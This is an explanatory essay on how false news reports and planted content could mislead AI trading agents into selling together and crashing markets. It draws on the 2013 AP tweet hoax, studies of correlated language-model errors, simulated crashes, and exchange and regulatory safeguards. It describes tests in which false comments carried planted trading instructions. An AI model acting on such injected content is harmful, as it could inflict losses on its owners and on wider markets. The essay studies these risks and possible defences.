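A single misled trading agent mostly harms its owner, but thousands misled at once could move a market. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, classifies the ways online content can manipulate AI agents and uses the term "systemic traps" for those that work through the interaction of many agents. According to The Decoder, Matija Franklin's example is a fabricated financial report that makes many trading agents sell at once, causing a "digital flash crash".

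This scenario is hypothetical. Franklin says that working demonstrations exist for every type of trap, but we can't infer from a demonstration how far prices would fall. That depends on how many agents read the report, how much they hold and how similarly they react.

The number of AI trading agents is growing. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). If each account sold $16,000 of shares on the same report, the total would be $2.4 billion, only about 5% of the value of the E-mini contracts traded in three minutes in 2013. Sales of that size would overwhelm the market for one small company's shares, although few of the accounts would own them.

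The evidence on how similarly agents react is better. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the remainders were. The remainders were more similar among more capable models. Similarity did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, so a firm can't count on getting an independent answer by using another developer's model.

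If these remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, $\sigma^2$ was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so $\rho$ was about 0.48. With 100 such agents, the typical size of the average remainder would be about seven times as large as if they decided independently.

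Acting alike is useful when trading agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Replacing random traders with copies of a language model kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large when only language models traded as when only random traders did.

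The test was harsh because the comments combined false news with planted instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and because they continued for all 100 rounds without a denial. The first denial of the AP tweet came in just over two minutes.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* comes closer to Franklin's scenario. Wang and Saxena asked three small, fast models from 2026 what to do with a shareholding after a fake headline, and again after the forged press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold everything both times. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in the same way, the fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the agents sold their whole holdings within one decision cycle. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. The number 400 depends on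 the size of the simulated market, so it doesn't show how many agents would crash a real one.

Other evidence suggests that agents don't always move together. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used a game in which players win by choosing the less popular side, so acting alike is a mistake. The strongest models' choices had a correlation of about 0.24, while weaker models' choices were almost uncorrelated. However, the strongest models herded less when they played only against each other. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models' final results varied less than people's, but the models kept prices near the true value in a type of experiment where people often create bubbles.

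*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that separate models made correlated errors in live trading calls, and that these errors leaned towards buying. If that is typical, false good news may be more dangerous than a false report of a bomb.

### The European Central Bank's simulations

Agents built on the same model can also disagree. In May 2026 the European Central Bank published simulations by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. Each simulated investor owned shares in a mutual fund and chose whether to withdraw. The fund could fail if its investments were weak or if too many investors withdrew.

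The researchers compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action pays best. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund could have survived everyone leaving. During training, staying had sometimes paid them nothing while withdrawing had always paid a small amount, so they had learned to withdraw.

The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund had medium strength, the right choice depended on what the others did. Identical models with identical instructions then made different guesses about each other, and some withdrew while others stayed. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their guesses became more similar and they took the same action.

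Withdrawing from a fund resembles selling on alarming news in that those who leave early do better than those who leave late. But withdrawals can destroy a sound fund, so investors who fear a run can cause one. Selling shares can't make a false report of a bomb true, and falling prices attract buyers who doubt the report. The simulated investors also received no false news.

The simulations are therefore better evidence about uncertain situations than about convincing hoaxes. When a model has no good reason to prefer one action, its copies may make different choices, which would give a market both buyers and sellers. A dramatic report from a trusted source gives all the copies a reason to sell at the same time. The Q-learning results also suggest that programs trained by trial and error on prices could overreact to a fall without reading the report that caused it.

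### Would a better reader have dismissed the tweet?

Some models are much less vulnerable to manipulation than others. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, still recognised the right company in 88% of the headlines altered by Rizvani and colleagues, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and less than 1% for FinBERT.

On unaltered headlines, the program earned less with o3 (16.8%) than with FinBERT (19.2%). The altered names reduced returns by an average of 3.7 percentage points with FinBERT and about 0.5 with o3. On these figures, o3 is the more profitable choice only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months is above roughly 75%.

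The results are less clear for false reports that anyone can read. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested five of its strongest false items on larger models, using five stocks. Two of the items were false facts about a company, and the other three kinds had one item each.

| Model | False facts | Vague shift in mood | Invented indicators | Several sources falsely agreeing | All five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
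| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-5 acted on the false facts, the items most like the AP tweet, less than half as often as GPT-4o did, though Wang and Saxena conclude from the last column that it is no safer. GPT-5 never acted on one false report for the two stocks it did not own, but acted on it in 33% to 100% of trials for the three it did. An owner has more reason to sell on a doubtful report, so this pattern may reflect caution rather than gullibility.

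The tests also labelled the false item as adversarial, which helped GPT-5. In a similar test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. GPT-5 might also have done worse without the label, but it dates from 2025, and newer models may be less likely to act on false reports.

Even a sceptical model might have sold in 2013. Suppose it starts out thinking that the tweet is 50% likely to be true. Suppose also that style errors like the ones in the tweet appear in one genuine AP tweet in 20 and in half of all hoaxes. The chance that the tweet is true is then

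$$q=\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.5}\approx 9\%$$

In the earlier comparison of selling at once with waiting, a trader had to be more than 25% sure that the report was true for selling at once to be better after prices had fallen 1%, but hardly sure before they moved. For a trader who is 9% sure, selling at once is better until prices have fallen about 0.36%. Prices barely moved for the first 15 seconds in 2013, and a model that reads a tweet in two seconds would have finished long before then. If it traded only for profit, it could have sold even after rating the report as probably false.

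Once prices were down 1%, a model that doubted the tweet would have had reason to buy, so sceptical models could have ended the fall sooner. That advantage depends on hackers continuing to make mistakes, and anyone can now use a language model to imitate the AP's style.

Replaying the 2013 tweet to a current model would not reliably show how it responds to false reports, because its training text includes many accounts of the hoax. A fair test needs a new false report from an equally trusted source, followed a few minutes later by denials. Wang and Saxena leave tests with contradictory reports about the same company to future work. Language models should have their clearest advantage over word scores when reading denials, since a model that understood Sam Hananel's tweet at 13:10:02 could have started buying when prices were near their lowest.

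## Where protection against false news should sit

A model that recognises a hoax protects the firm that uses it, but others can also help stop a false report. The owner of an account can make it harder to hack, a reader can look for a second source, an exchange can pause trading, and a regulator can pursue people who profit. The CFTC's technology advisory committee discussed all of these on 30 April 2013, a week after the AP tweet, at the end of a day spent mostly on other subjects. In *Opening Statement*, O'Malia (2013) said he wanted an open discussion rather than a "shoot first, aim later" strategy.

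### Making accounts harder to hack

Bart Chilton wanted protection to start at the source of false news. US law already prohibited deliberate or reckless false reports that could move commodity markets. According to the CFTC transcript, Chilton asked whether a regulated firm should face penalties if it was so reckless about security that hackers could publish through its accounts. In his example, hackers use a large investment bank's account to announce that crude oil is going to $150 or $200. Strangers who traded on the message would bear most of the losses from the bank's weak password, and a penalty would give the bank a reason to prevent those losses.

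The rule would have done nothing on 23 April, because the CFTC regulates neither the AP nor Twitter. Michael Gorham raised this at the meeting and was told that the rule would apply only to firms within the CFTC's jurisdiction. French regulators later fined a news agency, Bloomberg, but for publishing a forgery rather than for poor security.

Evelyn Fuhrer, another committee member, thought attacks would keep coming whatever firms did. She compared cyber security to disaster recovery 20 years earlier, when firms were learning that they had to plan for floods and terrorism. Chilton himself admitted that something similar to the AP hack had happened at the CFTC, which makes it harder to argue that every victim is reckless. The commissioners outlined no immediate action, according to *US regulators looking at dealing with social media* (2013), an AP report.

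Twitter moved faster, introducing a two-step login in May 2013, a month after the false tweet. Users who switched it on had to enter their password and then a code sent to their phone. The AP's hackers had got in with login details from a phishing page, so a second step would have stopped them unless they had also obtained the code, which a phishing page can ask for and pass on before it expires. At first, each account could use only one phone number, which was awkward for a newsroom where many people shared an account.

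The 2024 hack of the SEC's account exposed two more weaknesses. The second login step was optional, and SEC staff had asked for it to be switched off six months earlier because they were having trouble logging in. Codes sent by text message might not have helped, because the hackers had taken over the phone number. A physical security key protects much better against both phishing and phone-number takeovers, since it responds only to the genuine website and doesn't depend on a phone number.

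Secure logins are cheap and protect every reader. If better logins cut each source's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a convincing false report in the earlier 200-source example would fall from 87% to 18%. But much of the risk has nothing to do with passwords. The Vinci hoax was a forged email, and the United story was an old article and involved no hacking.

### Asking readers to check

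John Lothian thought the market had already provided the remedy. He told the committee that people who sold because of a single tweet had "learned a valuable lesson" and next time would check whether anyone else had the story before trading.

A corroboration rule would require a program to wait for a second newsroom to report a story before trading on it. The false tweet alone would not have made such a program sell, but falling prices might have if it also traded on those.

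Fuhrer was less reassured. "I actually think we got lucky," she said, because the hackers had used only one feed. If they had taken over several news organisations' accounts and posted similar messages, the reports would have seemed to confirm each other. Automated tweets are an easier way to fake agreement. When the broker MF Global ran into trouble, Lothian followed every tweet that mentioned it. The tweets went past very fast, and many were the same message, apparently sent by robots.

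The rule is also expensive for a firm that adopts it alone. Suppose a program trades 30 E-mini contracts on each of 100 important reports a year, one of which is false. Suppose also that by the time a second source confirms a true report, the price has moved 5 points. At $50 per point, the yearly cost of waiting is

$$99\times30\times\$50\times5=\$742{,}500$$

On the false report, the worst possible sale on 23 April would have been at 1557, followed by a purchase at 1573. Avoiding it saves

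$$1\times30\times\$50\times16=\$24{,}000$$

By waiting, the firm gives up about 30 times as much as it saves. On these numbers, the rule would break even only if nearly a quarter of the reports were false, and no firm would trust a source that was wrong that often. The 5-point figure is a guess, but even at a quarter of a point, the smallest E-mini price move, waiting would cost $37,125 a year.

Most of this money goes to faster rivals. If every firm waited, they would all start from the old price when the confirmation arrived, and each might earn about as much as before. But each firm could gain by trading early, and the more the others waited, the more quotes at the old price would be left for it. Even if every firm waited, investors who bought during the wait after a true report would pay too much.

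Larry Tabb doubted that anyone could police any of this. He said somebody had once found IBM's earnings early and traded on them before the official release. He asked, as a warning, whether regulators would have to impose a three-minute pause on every tick to give people time to check. The E-mini fell 64 ticks after the false tweet in 2013, so such pauses would have stretched the fall to more than three hours.

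A single three-minute pause just after the tweet would have been enough, because the first clear denial came 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the tweet. It would have been far too short for the United story, which went uncorrected for 23 minutes.

Themis Trading proposed slowing the whole market with a speed limit, noting that exchanges already equalise cable lengths for customers with computers in their data centres. Academics had suggested replacing continuous trading with auctions held about once every half second. Such changes could reduce the advantage of the fastest firms and might encourage market makers to leave their quotes in place, but they wouldn't give anyone enough time to check a news report with the White House.

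### Why no brake stopped trading

Chuck Vice of ICE preferred to put the protection at the exchange rather than in the news, by detecting the shape of a price spike and interrupting it regardless of the cause. He thought exchanges were "probably tilting at windmills" if they tried to imagine every way that bad data could reach them. When he entered the business, he said, most people thought exchanges should intervene as little as possible, but traders had come to prefer more intervention if it meant fewer spikes.

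This approach has a big advantage over the others, because the exchange doesn't have to decide whether a report is true. Several such brakes were already in place on 23 April, but none stopped the fall.

CME had two safeguards for sudden moves. One, called stop logic, prevents a chain reaction among stop-loss orders. According to IFM (2011), it takes effect when those orders would otherwise trade outside the range in which the exchange lets trades stand. Stop logic paused the E-mini in the crash of May 2010, after the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts, as Duffy (2010) of CME told the US Senate. The 2013 fall was larger, at 16 points, but took about 240 times as long.

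The other brake, "velocity logic", was five weeks old. CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2013) announced that it would start on 17 March. It interrupts trading if the price moves within one second by more than twice the larger of two standard ranges for the contract. The trading site NexusFi gives 6 points for both ranges in the E-mini, which makes the limit 12 points. If the ranges were the same in 2013, the price would have had to fall about 90 times as fast as it did to trigger the brake.

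A new system of price bands for individual shares had begun on 8 April. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the bands prevent trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%, and it doubles near the start and end of the day. If the price doesn't return within the band in 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The schedule published by the exchange operator Direct Edge (2013) added shares in weekly batches, so many were not yet covered on the day of the tweet.

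Coverage would have made little difference. If a share falls steadily by 1% over two minutes, its five-minute average falls by 0.2%, which leaves the price only about 0.8% below the average.

The market-wide circuit breakers were even further from halting trading. They compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close, and the Dow's lowest point was less than 0.1% below its own previous close.

| Brake | What triggers it | The fall on 23 April 2013 |
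|---|---|---|
| CME's velocity logic | About 12 points in one second | 16 points in about two minutes, or 0.13 points a second |
| Price bands for large shares | 5% from the five-minute average | About 0.8% for a share that fell with the market |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | 7% below the previous close | Less than 0.1%, judging by the Dow |

A repeat would probably not trigger today's trading halts either. The market-wide thresholds haven't changed since April 2013, when they replaced higher ones of 10%, 20% and 30%, measured on the Dow. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a two-minute pause in E-mini trading if the contract moves 3.5% within an hour, but lists it only for the hours when the US share market is closed.

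Velocity logic has become stricter in percentage terms, because its 12-point threshold is a smaller share of a higher price. With the E-mini at 5,200, 12 points is 0.23%. A 1% fall over two minutes would still be too slow to trigger it, at less than half a point a second.

The same trading pause should work much better against programs than against people. If many news-reading programs sold within the same second, the price could easily fall 12 points, which would stop trading. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, traders can then enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match them until the likely opening price is within a wider range or the exchange has checked it a set number of times. The pause gives market makers time to return, but it is usually too short for a denial to arrive, so anyone who still believed the report could sell as soon as trading resumed.

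An exchange could halt trading more readily and for longer, for example for five minutes after any fall of 0.5% within two minutes. Under this rule, E-mini trading on 23 April would have stopped at about 13:09 and resumed at about 13:14, after the AP's formal statement. The investor in the earlier example, with a stop-loss order at 1560, would probably have kept the contract.

On turbulent days, this rule would stop trading even without false news. If the market typically moves 4% in a day, the formula used earlier for the Pentagon picture gives a typical movement of about 0.29% over two minutes. Falls of 0.5% would then occur in about 4% of two-minute periods, or roughly eight times a day. Trading would stop for a total of 40 minutes on the kind of day when people most need to sell. As the Vinci case showed, a halt on one exchange can also move the selling to another.

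### Finding out who profits

Irene Aldridge's proposal to track traders who repeatedly profit from hoaxes would work after a hoax has happened. Repeat hoaxers would have to worry about being caught for their earlier hoaxes.

Profit alone is a poor test of wrongdoing, because a fast firm might make money from every hoax by reacting first. Chris Hehmeyer reminded the committee that fast trading isn't necessarily illegal. Positions taken before the false report are better evidence, because they can't be a reaction to it.

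Suppose an innocent trader has a 5% chance of holding a suspiciously well-timed position before any one hoax. The chance of doing so before four unrelated hoaxes is

$$0.05^4=\frac{1}{160{,}000}$$

Among 100,000 traders, there would still be about a 46% chance that at least one innocent person had such a record. After five hoaxes, the chance falls to 3%. The method therefore needs either many hoaxes or other evidence, such as messages between the trader and the hackers. It also depends on knowing who controls each account. The CFTC adopted its pending rule on that later in the year.

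The hackers may have made no trading profits to trace on 23 April. Fuhrer thought they were probably not the people who made money, and the later indictment doesn't accuse them of trading. Tracking profits can't deter someone who wants only publicity or disruption, but it could help against people who plant stories for money, and it requires little more than some paperwork from honest traders. There was plenty of room to improve tracing, since Gorham said he knew of no case in his 18 years at CME in which anyone had traced a false rumour.

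Steven Joachim of FINRA thought the discussion was focused on the wrong danger. He worried about hackers who broke into a trading account and sent a huge number of orders in a short time. Such hackers can place orders directly, whereas the hackers who took over the AP's account could only influence orders by misleading people or programs into trading. Pre-trade limits are the natural defence against a break-in to a trading account, and Joachim's worry is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on checking the news.

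### What regulators did next

The tweet made a CFTC project that was already under way more urgent. Gary Gensler promised a "concept release", which Firstpost described as the first tentative step towards possible rules. That September, the CFTC published its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), which cited the hack in a short section on "data reasonability checks". The CFTC asked firms how much their programs used news and social media, and how they checked this information before trading on it.

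The idea of a reasonability check came from an industry recommendation about market data. A program can compare a new price with the last one and reject it if the difference is too large. A report of an explosion has no previous value to compare against, so the nearest equivalent is to check other sources, which brings back the disadvantage of waiting.

The industry didn't want new rules. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, surveyed firms about the controls they already used. Writing for CME, Durkin (2013) argued that further regulation would be "largely redundant" and that the CFTC should set broad principles instead of detailed requirements. CME had an interest in avoiding the expense, but it had also introduced many of its own safeguards before any regulator asked.

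In November 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules anyway. *Regulation Automated Trading*, usually called Regulation AT, would have required order limits, testing and monitoring, and made more trading firms register. CME Group objected that it would add many new federal requirements to protections that already existed. The most unpopular part would have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. That might have helped settle arguments about who sold first, but firms regarded the code as their most valuable secret. Firms still objected to a revised version in 2016, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020.

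Its replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles adopted in December 2020, was close to what CME had wanted. CME Group (2020) had argued that controls such as velocity logic were already working. The principles require exchanges to have rules and pre-trade controls against disruption, and to tell the CFTC about serious incidents. They leave the choice of controls to each exchange and do not mention false news.

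US regulators have mostly relied on existing rules for AI too. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their obligations still apply when they use AI. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. That proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, so it would have done little about hoaxes.

An EU law known as MiFID II has set detailed rules for trading programs since January 2018. Firms must test their programs, limit their orders, watch them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once. These duties apply whether a program uses a word list or a language model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds stricter duties for a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring but not trading. Another EU law, in force since January 2025, makes financial firms manage the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers.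 It may cover some paid data services, but it mainly addresses outages and break-ins rather than false stories delivered by a news feed that is working normally.

The UK kept the MiFID rules on trading programs when it left the EU, and in August 2025 its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how well firms were applying them. Under the British, European and American rules described here, a firm may still let a program sell on a single unconfirmed tweet if the order is within its limits.
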